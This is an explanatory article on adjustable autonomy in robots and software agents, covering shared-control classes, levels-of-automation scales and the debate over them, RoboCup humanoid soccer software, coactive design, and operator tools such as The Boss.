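# Adjustable autonomy in robots: how people share control, and how such robots are debugged and tested

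## What adjustable autonomy means and how a robot agent is built

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change, while a robot or software agent runs, which decisions it makes itself and which a person makes. Suppose a humanoid robot in a practice soccer match has lost sight of the ball and, relying on an old estimate of the ball's position, sets off towards a part of the field where it will be no use. The developer watching can leave every decision to the robot, because its camera may detect the ball on the way and its software will then correct the plan. The developer can instead choose the destination by clicking on a better spot on a map of the field, and let the robot work out the route. Or the developer can steer the robot there with a joystick, choosing both the destination and the route.

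Engineers call the person in this position the operator, and they call steering by joystick "teleoperation". A level of autonomy is a named way of dividing decisions, such as teleoperation, waypoint control or full autonomy. A transfer of control is the moment when the right to make a decision passes from one party to another. The soccer robot's autonomy is adjustable because the developer can switch between levels while the robot walks, without stopping it to load a different program.

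*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. Researchers differ on who adjusts that autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes agents that vary their own autonomy and hand decisions to others, usually people, in key situations. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) uses "variable autonomy" as another name for adjustable autonomy, but its typical case is a user who takes or gives up control. The user may do so for some subsystems and not others. For example, an operator could steer the soccer robot's legs while its software keeps turning the head to look for the ball.

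### Why neither fixed arrangement is enough

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *A review of shared control in robot navigation* that full autonomy and full manual control both remain hard to achieve in real environments, because surroundings are uncertain and operations complex. A fully autonomous robot has no human operator to take over when it meets a situation its software cannot handle. Methnani and colleagues also point out that operators who stay out of the loop lose skill and lose track of what is happening, so they are badly placed to step in when the system breaks down.

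Permanent remote control, by contrast, makes the operator a bottleneck, because they must approve or steer every step. They may also lack the information to steer well. The problem grows with several robots, since an operator can attend to only one at a time. O'Keeffe, Ward and Villing observe in *Improving Task Performance through High Level Shared Control of Multiple Robots* that under many control schemes an unattended robot stands idle. They give the example of a rescue robot. A person would direct the search better, but if instructions are slow to come, the robot should keep searching, because survivors' chances fall with every delay.

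Electric Elves, the project behind the work of Scerri and colleagues, shows both drawbacks in an office. Researchers at the University of Southern California each had a software assistant called Friday, which among other chores had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. Friday often lacked reliable information about where its user was. It could ask the user, who knew, but constant questions were a nuisance, and the other attendees were left waiting when a question went unanswered. The best-informed party is therefore not always the right one to decide, since a late answer can be worse than a rough guess made in time.

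*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap, lists the strengths and limits of people and machines, lack of user trust, and questions of liability among the reasons for adjusting autonomy. Adjustability also brings problems of its own, because an operator who trusts the robot too much will rarely intervene, and one who trusts it too little will intervene too often. Either habit can make the pair perform badly, even when the mechanism for changing control works as designed.

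### Who does the adjusting

A system may let the person, the agent, or both start a transfer of control. The person starts it when the developer clicks on a new target. The agent can start it by taking control, as a car does when it detects a coming collision and brakes, or by giving control away, as Friday did when it asked its user a question. Researchers call it mixed initiative when either side may start the transfer. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a 2006 assembly study in which people worked with a team of robots. When the operator could interrupt as well as answer requests for help, the work succeeded more often but took longer than when only the robots could start a transfer.

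If the person and the software can both issue the same kind of command, some part of the system, called the allocation authority, has to choose which command the robot obeys. Starting a transfer of control does not settle that choice. The allocation authority may be the operator, part of the robot's autonomous software, or a separate component.

### Six ways to share control

O'Keeffe and colleagues list six classes of shared control, a scheme they credit to Enes and Book's 2010 conference paper, *Blended Shared Control of Zermelo's Navigation Problem*.

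| Class | Who commands what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traded control | Either the person or the software commands everything, and control passes whole between them | A robot arm that a person steers until the grasp, when the software takes over for the precise movements |
| Indirect shared control | The person commands everything; the software influences the person through the information it presents | A car that warns its driver on drifting out of the lane |
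| Coordinated control | The person gives a simple command and the software turns it into detailed movements | A telepresence robot that drives itself to a point the user has picked |
| Collaborative control | The person and the software command different inputs | A car whose driver steers while cruise control works the throttle |
| Virtual constraint | The person commands, and the software alters any command that would break a limit | A remotely driven robot that slows near an obstacle, however far the operator pushes the stick |
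| Blended shared control | Both command at once and a mixing function combines the two | An assistive robot with a dial that sets the robot's share |

Most of these classes describe how commands combine at one moment, and that arrangement can stay fixed for a machine's whole life. Autonomy is adjustable when somebody can change the arrangement during operation, as a driver does by switching cruise control on and off. Traded control is the exception among these classes because it consists entirely of such changes.

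The simplest way to blend control is a weighted average, u = (1 − α)h + αr, where h is the person's command, r is the robot's, and α runs from 0 (all person) to 1 (all robot). *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) let participants adjust α with a dial during a task, and examined which setting they preferred, how often they changed it, and how far apart two settings had to be before they noticed a difference. In Enes and Book's experiment, blending led to faster completion than manual control alone on a task derived from the classic problem of steering a vessel through a current in the least time. Averaging can also fail when both commands are sound. If the person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the average of the two commands leads straight into it.

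These classes can be combined, as O'Keeffe and colleagues did with coordinated and traded control in their soccer robots. The operator had two commands, "move to" and "kick to". One click on a map of the field set the destination, and another set the direction to face. The robot then found its own way around obstacles or chose the type and power of the kick. When no valid human command was in force, the robot went back to playing autonomously. In the practice match, the developer's click on the map is coordinated control, and the return to autonomous play is traded control.

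### Where the idea came from

Adjustable autonomy grew out of research on supervisory control, a field that the engineer Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped shape from the 1970s. Under supervisory control, a person gives occasional instructions and receives information continually, while a computer on the machine controls its movements from moment to moment. This suited remote machines because the fast feedback stayed on the machine, so a slow communication link delayed the next instruction but did not make the machine unstable. Supervisory control also let engineers automate a job piece by piece and leave the parts they could not yet automate to the supervisor.

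By the late 1990s, researchers were using the term "adjustable autonomy" for changing the division of control between person and machine during operation, and in 1999 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a spring symposium on it. The 25 papers listed in AAAI's *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* range well beyond robots, covering refineries, manufacturing cells, scheduling, route advice for drivers, the operation of a planned space telescope and the remote driving of vehicles. Many of these agents had no body, which is why researchers in this field write about "agents" and "decisions" where a roboticist might write about robots and movements.

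Roboticists later used the terms "sliding autonomy" and "variable autonomy" for much the same idea. The roadmap *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* said in 2024 that most existing approaches still moved between a few predefined levels, and that few considered users' preferences. Newer systems are less tied to fixed levels. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes variable autonomy as shifting decisions in response to context, workload, mission phase or the robot's condition. Its planner, for robots that take apart electric-vehicle batteries, lets operators change the objective mid-job in ordinary language.

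### RoboCup soccer

RoboCup is an international robotics competition that began in 1997 and is normally held once a year. According to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), its founders set the goal of a humanoid team that beats the human world champions by 2050, and humanoids first took part in 2002. For years the Humanoid League ran alongside a second humanoid league, the Standard Platform League, in which every team programmed the same model of robot. RoboCup merged the two into the Humanoid Soccer League, which played for the first time in Incheon, South Korea, from 30 June to 6 July 2026. RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026) sets out three divisions by height and weight. The Middle Division admits robots under 125 cm and 25 kg, in teams of up to three or up to five. B-Human, a team from the University of Bremen and the German Research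 Center for Artificial Intelligence, won that division. On 5 July it also won the first match between humanoid teams of eleven, beating HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4:0. The robots must play autonomously, and B-Human's *At a Glance* notes that team members may not intervene during a game. Operators can therefore control the robots only in practice, debugging and research trials. In practice matches, B-Human's developers keep one means of control, a wireless emergency switch that can halt the robots at any time, which B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) lists among the year's additions.

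### The software inside a soccer robot

B-Human plays with the K1, a humanoid from Booster Robotics that is about 95 cm tall and has 22 movable joints. Its software, some 150,000 lines of code, repeatedly reads the sensors, estimates what is going on, chooses an action and sends commands to the motors, a cycle that roboticists call sense-think-act. Camera images arrive 60 times a second, while the joints report their positions and accept commands 500 times a second. To handle these different rates, the software divides the work among parallel threads, as B-Human's *Architecture* describes. Separate threads handle images, movement and sound, including the referee's whistle. Another thread combines their results and decides what to do. The last exchanges debugging data with a developer's computer and is inactive during real games.

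In the first stage, sensing, a neural network finds the ball and the other robots in each image, and separate routines find the field lines and their crossings. These detections can be imprecise, show a ball where there is none, or miss one in plain view. The next stage merges them over time into a world model, the robot's estimate of where it, the ball and the other players are. The software keeps several hypotheses about the ball, some that it is rolling and some that it is at rest, and uses the most probable. It also keeps a small set of candidate positions for the robot and tests them against the detected field lines.

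Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), in *B-Human '26*, estimate that the error in the robot's position is typically below about 10 cm. They base this on an informal comparison of recorded data with match videos and have not measured the error systematically against an external tracking system. The robot's model of opponents is less complete, because teammates do not share what they see of them and each robot knows only those it has seen recently. A robot can therefore make a sensible decision and still walk to the wrong place because its model of the field is wrong.

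The behaviour layer picks the action, and B-Human splits it into two parts. The strategy part decides broadly what the robot should do next: try to score, pass to another robot, or go to a certain spot on the field. The skill part works out details such as the type of kick or the path around an obstacle. It can also override the strategy, for instance to contest the ball with a nearby opponent or to stay out of an area closed under the rules. An operator's click on the map is equivalent to the strategy's order to go to a certain spot, so a designer can feed it in at the same point and keep the skill part. The operator must then expect the skill part to sometimes override the click, as it does the strategy's orders.

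Below the behaviour layer, motion software turns requests into joint movements. B-Human's robots walk, kick and stand up using control policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. They walk at up to 2 m/s. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another team's robot with similar layers, ARTEMIS, the adult-sized champion of 2024. Its balance and leg control runs 1,000 times a second so that the robot stays upright even when the layers above update more slowly. This separation also lets a person share control. Operators in the trials of O'Keeffe and colleagues sent roughly one command every ten to twelve seconds, which is frequent enough for choosing destinations but far too slow for keeping a two-legged robot upright.

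Robots on a team also depend on one another's radio messages. RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) allows each team 12,000 messages per game, of at most 512 bytes each. B-Human's messages include the sender's location, where it is heading and information about the ball. Without a central computer to assign jobs, each robot works out positions for the whole team. It uses the last location it sent for itself, even if it has a newer estimate, so that all the robots start from the same numbers and reach the same answer. Lost messages can still lead to different answers, and Hasselbring and colleagues tuned the system to favor having two players chase the ball over having none. An operator who sends one robot elsewhere may therefore cause others to move too. If that robot was going for the ball, its next message can show that a teammate is now better placed to reach it.

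### State machines and behaviour trees

Developers mostly use two notations to describe how a robot chooses its next action. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, illustrate both with a small mission in which a robot must find a ball, pick it up and place it somewhere. One is the state machine, which consists of states, in each of which the robot does one thing, and transitions, which move it to another state when some event occurs. The robot starts in "find ball" and moves to "pick ball" when it has found the ball. "Pick ball" contains smaller states, in which the robot approaches the ball if it is out of reach and then grasps it. If the grasp succeeds, the robot moves to "place ball", and then the mission ends. B-Human programs some of its skills this way in its own language, which Röfer (2026) presents in *CABSL 2*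 as a way to describe behaviour as a hierarchy of state machines.

A behaviour tree puts the actions at the tips of a branching structure. At regular intervals, a signal called the tick travels down the branches from the root, and every part it reaches returns success, failure or "running". The two main kinds of branching point are sequences and selectors. A sequence tries its branches in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A selector, which Filippone and colleagues call a fallback node, tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. In the example, the root is a sequence of finding the ball, picking it up and placing it. Picking it up is a smaller sequence that begins with a selector. The selector checks whether the ball is close and, if it is not, runs "approach ball". Once the selector returns success, the tick moves on to "grasp ball".

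The two notations differ when something goes wrong partway through a task. Suppose the ball rolls out of sight while the robot is approaching it. In the tree, the next tick starts from the root and reaches "find ball" first, so the robot can go back to searching without an extra instruction. In the state machine, the robot stays in "approach ball" unless the programmer has added a transition for losing the ball.

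## Choosing the levels of control for each function

Before writing a state machine or behaviour tree that accepts commands from a person, a designer has to decide which commands to include and what the robot will control itself. The first step is to list the robot's functions, which for a soccer robot include looking around, working out where it is, choosing a role in the team, walking and kicking. Designers easily leave out perception, but either the person or the robot has to point the camera.

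The designer then asks who can perform each function, and how well, given what the operator can see and how long a command takes to arrive. A person with a joystick cannot balance a two-legged robot over a radio link, but may spot a ball in the camera image that the software has missed. The designer also decides who must be able to override whom, and which other functions an override switches off, since an operator who takes over the legs may still want the robot to avoid obstacles itself.

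If each of five functions is controlled by either the person or the robot, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, far more than an operator can remember during a match. The designer therefore picks the few that suit recognisable situations, names each one, and merges any two that look the same to the operator.

Each level also needs a rule for how it ends. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) takes two such rules from earlier research on automation. Under management by exception, the robot continues until the operator notices a problem and stops it. This works when failures are easy to see. Under management by consent, the operator agrees to a limited task, such as reaching a marked spot, and the robot signals when it has finished. Management by consent is safer when the automation's limits are hard to spot or when nobody is watching.

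### Ten levels and four kinds of function

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea machines. The later, widely copied version has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
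| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges that necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The ten-level scale combines several questions in one number. Levels 2 to 4 concern who finds the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. All ten levels describe a decision, so they are of little help to a designer working out whether the person or the robot should point the camera.

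*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision, and gives each of these four functions its own level from fully manual to fully automatic. Separate levels can describe a robot that would have no obvious number on a single scale. For example, a soccer robot might gather images and estimate its position automatically, leave the choice of destination to the operator, and then walk there by itself.

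To choose levels using the model, the designer first proposes one for each kind of function and considers its likely effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and manual skill. If these effects are acceptable, the designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. A robot in a practice match can therefore choose its own kicks, because a bad kick does little harm, but giving the same freedom to a machine that could injure someone would need more justification.

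### Five modes on one robot

Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University designed five modes for a pair of small wheeled robots that one person supervised from a laptop. The operator chose the mode, and the robot kept some control over its behaviour within that mode.

| Mode | The operator's part | The robot's part |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | None, apart from changing the mode | Wanders and maps its surroundings |
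| Goal-biased autonomy | Marks areas of interest or danger on a map | Weighs the marks against its other behaviours when choosing where to go |
| Waypoints and heuristics | Places destinations, and arrows that suggest a direction | Works its way along them around obstacles |
| Intelligent teleoperation | Steers with a joystick | Treats the joystick as a desired direction and adjusts it for risk |
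| Dormant | None until the operator wakes the robot | Stays idle |

Goal-biased autonomy was still at an early design stage in 2001. The order of the modes reflects how long the operator can ignore the robot. A teleoperated robot can achieve the most, but its usefulness drops sharply as soon as the operator turns away. A robot following waypoints stays useful until it reaches the last one, and a wandering robot achieves less but keeps going indefinitely. Goodrich and colleagues drew curves of this decline from expectation and had not yet run experiments to test them. Their rule of thumb was that a robot handles a narrower range of tasks as its autonomy rises. This was true of their own robot, whose only fully autonomous behaviour was to wander and make maps.

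Crandall and Goodrich, in a companion paper also titled *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, explain how they built three of the levels from one control program. The program starts from an input vector, meaning a suggested direction and strength of movement. Under teleoperation the vector comes from the joystick, under waypoint control it is the sum of the pulls from the icons on the map, and under full autonomy it simply points straight ahead. The seven sonar sensors nearest to that direction then vote on it. If a sensor's distance reading d is 40 inches or less, its vote is R(d − 40)/40, where R is a fixed weight for that sensor. This is negative and pushes the robot away, more strongly as the obstacle gets closer. Above 65 inches the sensor casts a fixed positive vote, and in between it casts none. The program adds everything up as vectors:

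x = 1.4m cos θ + Σ Vᵢ cos φᵢ

y = 1.4m sin θ + Σ Vᵢ sin φᵢ

Here m and θ are the strength and angle of the input, 1.4 is the weight it receives, and Vᵢ and φᵢ are the vote and angle of each sensor. The robot heads in the direction of (x, y) unless a final check predicts that it would soon leave the area its sonars show to be clear. In that case the program vetoes the direction and needs a new input.

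Because the veto comes after the input, the same protection applies at every level, and adding a level requires only a new source of input. But the veto covers only obstacles that the sonars detect. Goodrich and colleagues also describe how an operator can override the veto under teleoperation by pushing the joystick towards an obstacle for long enough.

### A dial, and degrees of help

Some functions suit a continuous setting better than named modes. The developers of the TinMan robotic wheelchair, which featured at the 1999 AAAI symposium, had found that in crowded places the chair often stopped or turned against its user's wishes. Users usually responded with a manual override that temporarily switched off the safety features. The developers explored two alternatives. One was an autonomy dial, which the user could turn anywhere between manual and automatically guided driving. The other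 was for the chair to recognise that it was stuck and hand over control itself. A dial makes sense for steering, because the chair can do more or less of the work. It would be of little use for assigning roles in a soccer team, because a robot cannot partly take on a role such as goalkeeper.

At the same symposium, Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, classified delegation by how much the person specifies. Delegation is closed when the person specifies the actions and open when the person specifies only a goal. The agent can also give different levels of help. Suppose an operator sends a soccer robot to a spot beside the left goalpost. In literal help, the robot only goes there. In overhelp, it goes there and also does something useful that the operator did not request, such as tracking an opponent. In critical help,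 it guards the left side from a different spot because the first is blocked. In hyper-critical help, it leaves the post to chase a loose ball, judging that this serves the operator's wider goal of winning.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disagreements collaborative conflicts, because they arise from the agent's willingness to help. B-Human's skill code can produce one whenever it overrides a destination to contest the ball. In a later paper, *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (2001), Falcone and Castelfranchi add that autonomy depends on who may reopen the negotiation and on how closely the person checks the work. A designer who specifies a level as "go to this spot" therefore also has to state how far the robot may depart from the order.

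### The case for designing interdependence

Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), distinguishes two meanings of autonomy that a single scale combines. Self-sufficiency, the descriptive dimension, is how far a robot can do a task without help. Self-directedness, the prescriptive dimension, is how free it is from outside control while doing the task. For example, a soccer robot may be good at free kicks but not allowed to take them, or the reverse. Bradshaw argues that both dimensions need to be measured for a particular task and situation. Castelfranchi divides autonomy more finely, according to whether an agent depends on others for information, its interpretation, know-how, planning or monitoring.

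In *Coactive Design* (2010), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues added a third dimension, how well a robot supports interdependence. This is its ability to help others and accept their help. They object that earlier approaches, including adjustable autonomy, treat joint work mainly as a matter of who gets which task, and that nobody designs a way for the person to contribute to a task once the robot has it. They distinguish hard dependencies, which are essential contributions, from soft dependencies, which are optional but useful, such as a warning or a report that one is running late.

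They tried the idea with twelve people, who collected coloured blocks in a set order in teams of two to eight. Players could see only the room they were in. About 60 per cent of what the players said to one another was about their progress or where the blocks were, though they didn't need to share either to finish the task. All the players were human, so the pilot doesn't show whether a robot that reported as often would be a help or a nuisance. The group later used the same blocks world to study the effects of adding autonomy to a robot teammate.

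Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in a longer paper also titled *Coactive Design*, set three requirements for the connection between person and robot:

- **Observability:** each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the other, and can interpret what the other shows.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.
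- **Directability:** each party can direct the other's behaviour and can take direction in return.

The designer aims to let people and robots observe, predict and direct each other just enough to support the chosen ways of working together, since too much information can be as troublesome as too little. To decide how much is enough, Johnson and colleagues fill in a table with a row for every ability that a task requires. For each possible division of the work, one column rates whoever performs the task and another rates whoever could support them. In the performer's column, green means full ability, yellow means ability that is not fully reliable, orange means too little ability, and red means none. In the supporter's column, green means help would make the work more efficient, yellow means it would make the work more reliable, orange means the task cannot be done without it, and red means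 no help is possible. If a robot sometimes misjudges whether it can drive over an obstacle, both the robot and the person who could advise it get yellow. The designer can work out from these ratings that the robot must ask for advice at a predictable point, the person must be able to see the obstacle, and the answer must change what the robot does.

### How the method fared in a competition

IHMC used coactive design in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid remotely, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and open a valve. The team used the table to choose a different arrangement for each part of the job. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put its effort into reliable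 walking software. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, so the team left that to the operator. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand reliably, so the team kept both ways of doing it.

The operator usually moved the robot's arms by dragging virtual arms on the screen, and the virtual arms turned red when a position was out of reach. This method accounted for 99 per cent of arm commands in the five hose runs. The remaining one per cent controlled individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed three of the five runs without those commands. A designer who chose levels of control by how often operators used them would probably have removed joint control.

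The team revised its automation in a similar way. It first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it from start to finish, but the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. In the final version, the operator could see each upcoming step and change, repeat or skip it. Half of the 50 scripts in the hose runs needed no intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose, and the team recovered from all eight.

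IHMC won with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up. The result shows that coactive design can produce a strong system, but not how much of the margin came from the method, because the teams also differed in their walking software, displays and operators. Some of the table's entries are now out of date. Software such as B-Human's now finds balls and other robots in camera images, a kind of task that IHMC left to a person in 2013. Johnson and colleagues expect such changes and advise designers to update the table as the robot improves.

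### The dispute over levels

Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan himself has said the levels were never meant to prescribe designs. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues called them incomplete and insufficient for designing teams of people and machines. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on this debate. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop one of the main scales, opened it by arguing for more detailed levels, with an account of how people respond to each.

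The harshest reply came from Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They re-examined an analysis of 18 experiments that had found consistent effects of more automation on people's performance, and noted that only four of the experiments had used participants other than students. To those four they added an unpublished study of their own with licensed nuclear plant operators. More automation went with better performance of the routine main task in one of the five studies and worse performance in another, and the other three showed no correlation. Five studies are too few to prove that levels have no effect on skilled workers, but they undermine any claim that a designer can predict the effect from a level's place on a scale.

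Jamieson and Skraaning also cite people who had tried to use levels at work. Several airlines gave their pilots a strict ranking of automation levels, then dropped it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did. EE World Online, in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, also reported the complaint that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. For example, the 2016 version of the scale for cars published by the engineering body SAE left out automatic emergency braking, so a car could take over the brakes without this counting towards its level.

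Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defends levels of control as one design choice among several. In Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the designer picks a level for each function, from manual control through various kinds of assistance to full autonomy, and the level can change over time. Setting levels by function avoids the objection to a single number for a whole machine. The choice matters to Endsley because the problem of operators being left out of the loop gets worse as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, which *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the automation conundrum.

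The two sides disagree less about practice than their language suggests. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) proposes using levels to sketch a system and coactive design to work out the details and test them. Johnson and colleagues accept that the alternatives in their table can serve as the options in adjustable autonomy. The defenders are right that operators need a short menu of named options and designers need a starting point. But the critics have the better method for working out what the operator must see, what the robot will do next and how either can correct the other, because a level's name does not specify these things.

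### A table for a soccer robot

A developer who wants to take part in practice matches might begin with four levels. The first draft below divides the work as B-Human's software does and adds a joystick and a clickable map.

| Function | Teleoperation | Waypoint control | Assigned role | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Operator turns the head | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Localising | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
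| Choosing a role | Operator, by where they steer | Operator, by the spot they click | Operator picks from a list | Robot, using teammates' messages |
| Walking | Operator sets speed and direction; robot balances | Operator sets the destination; robot finds the route and balances | Robot | Robot |
| Kicking | Operator picks the moment and direction; robot performs the kick | Operator picks the target; robot picks the type and power of kick | Robot | Robot |

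The "walking" row contains the most dangerous mistake. At the three higher levels, the robot avoids collisions as part of planning its route. Under teleoperation it doesn't plan a route, and if the joystick's commands go straight to the motion software, they bypass the code that steers around other robots. An operator who has just switched from waypoint control may assume that the robot is still avoiding obstacles, and so not watch for them. Collision avoidance needs its own row, and the simplest entry is the one Crandall and Goodrich chose, a check that every command must pass whatever its source. The operator also needs to see which obstacles the robot has detected, because the check cannot prevent a collision with an opponent missing from the robot's world model.

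The robot handles "Localising" at every level, but the operator may still need a way to correct it. When the robot's position estimate is wrong, the map shows the operator the same wrong position, so the operator can't tell from the map that a click has sent the robot to the wrong place. IHMC's display addressed a comparable problem by laying a virtual hose over the live sensor data. Any error showed up as a gap between the two, and the operator closed it by dragging the virtual hose into place. A soccer developer could lay the expected field lines over the camera picture and let the operator correct the robot's position in the same way.

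If the operator turns the head to follow an opponent, the camera may see too few field lines for the robot to keep track of its position. The robot then returns to full autonomy with a poor estimate of where it is. The developer could leave the head to the robot at all four levels, or have the robot resume scanning whenever the operator lets go of the control.

The remaining mistake is that the table includes teammates only in the last column, although they react at every level. If the operator makes one robot the striker and the others don't receive that information, their own calculations may send a second robot to the ball. The robot's messages to its team must therefore include the operator's choice, and the table needs an entry for who sends it.

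## Building an agent that people can redirect while it runs

A table of functions specifies who decides what at each level, but the operator also needs a way to change what the program is doing. If a soccer robot's software is one long loop that reads the camera and moves the legs, the operator can only switch the loop off and steer by joystick. To change the robot's destination while leaving the walking and looking to the robot, the operator needs a separate named task in the program, such as "go to spot", that a person can find, stop and restart with a new target.

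The operator also has to see which tasks are running and why, because a robot that swerves for no visible reason may be avoiding something off the screen. The operator must be able to give commands at several layers, from "defend" down to "turn the head left". The allocation authority needs a rule for settling conflicts between the operator's commands and the software's.

An agent that people can redirect while it runs needs more than a single switch between manual and automatic control. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) list four things that a level of autonomy can refer to: how complex the commands are, how many subsystems the software controls, when the software may override a person, and how long it runs unattended. They say designers should aim to let people intervene as much as possible while requiring them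 to do so as little as possible.

### A pilot made of small agents

Paul Scerri and Nancy Reed of Linköping University in Sweden built EASE (the End-user Actor Specification Environment), a set of graphical tools for making simulated characters, such as the pilots in an air-combat simulator. *Real-time Control of Intelligent Agents* (2000) presents EASE together with The Boss, a tool for giving those characters orders while they run.

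An EASE pilot consists of many small programs, called agents, each responsible for one aspect of the pilot's behaviour. An agent can delegate part of its job to another agent under a contract, and these contracts form a hierarchy. Each agent runs a simple state machine in which some states represent success and others failure. An agent makes its success transition when all the agents it has contracted are in success states, and its failure transition when any of them is in a failure state.

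In Scerri and Reed's example, a pilot flies a patrol. Three agents are active at the start: a mission agent that manages the route, an avoid agent that keeps the aircraft away from obstacles, and a smooth agent that prevents extreme manoeuvres. As the flight goes on, the mission agent contracts a waypoint agent for each point on the route, and further agents deal with particular obstacles.

The agents at the bottom of the hierarchy negotiate over what the aircraft does next. A process called a factory keeps proposing actions, and each agent scores every proposal by how well it would serve that agent's own task. The invented scores below illustrate this for an aircraft with an obstacle ahead and a waypoint to the left.

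| Proposed turn | Waypoint agent | Avoid agent | Smooth agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Slight left | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Straight on | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The slight left turn wins as a compromise, although it is no agent's first choice. EASE combines the scores with a fuzzy logic method that is more elaborate than adding them up. Scoring whole proposals also helps prevent the collisions that averaging two sound commands can cause, because the agents score "straight on" as a separate option and the avoid agent gives it zero.

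### Skipping a waypoint with The Boss

The Boss displays the active agents as a tree, with the name and current state of each. Buttons open the calculation behind an agent's latest score, its priority or its next transition. A user who thinks an agent is making a mistake can therefore check whether its reasoning is wrong or whether it has correctly allowed for something the user overlooked.

The user can then change the tree by ending a contract, creating an agent or pausing one. Suppose the user wants the aircraft to skip the first waypoint and fly directly to the second:

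1. The user selects the agent for the first waypoint and clicks "end success".
2. That agent ends its contracts with any agents below it, leaves the negotiation and enters a dummy success state.
3. The mission agent detects the success state and makes the same transition as if the aircraft had arrived.
4. The mission agent contracts a new agent for the second waypoint, which joins the negotiation.
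5. The factory continues to propose turns, and the scores now favour those that lead towards the second waypoint.

The mission agent needs no special code for the command, because agents already join and leave the negotiation during a normal flight and the command just causes one more departure. The avoid and smooth agents stay in the negotiation, so the new course still takes account of obstacles and violent turns. Scerri and Reed (2001) make the general point in *Making Adjustable Autonomy Easier with Teamwork* that the properties that make a team of agents robust to change also make it a good basis for accepting changes from a user.

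However, the reported success is false. If the aircraft was supposed to photograph the first waypoint, a later task may rely on a photograph that does not exist. Reporting "end fail" would be accurate, but it triggers whatever the designer specified for failure, which might be to abandon the patrol. A third result, "skipped", would keep the record accurate, but the designer would have to add a transition for it to every contractor.

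To create an agent, the user picks a type and fills in any details it needs, such as a location, and the agent starts work at once. In early evaluations, this was especially useful for testing. If the user creates a waypoint agent while the mission's own is still running, the two will score turns for different destinations, and the aircraft may head somewhere between them. The user can prevent this by first pausing the mission's agent, which also pauses everything below it.

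Reed (2005), in *A User Controlled Approach to Adjustable Autonomy*, returned to simulated fighter pilots and concluded that letting users change the agents' behaviour during a run produced a better and more flexible system. According to Reed, designers work more productively, a system can enter service earlier, instructors have less to do in training exercises, and users can help when the agents meet a situation that nobody foresaw. The examples come from simulation. With a physical robot, a mistaken command can damage the machine, and the software cannot read the exact state of the world.

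### Three layers at the Johnson Space Center

Meanwhile, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston were working with real hardware. Their architecture, 3T, has three tiers. The planner works out which tasks will reach a goal. The sequencer breaks each task into steps and tries alternative methods when one fails. The bottom tier consists of skills, which are small control routines that can run hundreds of times a second.

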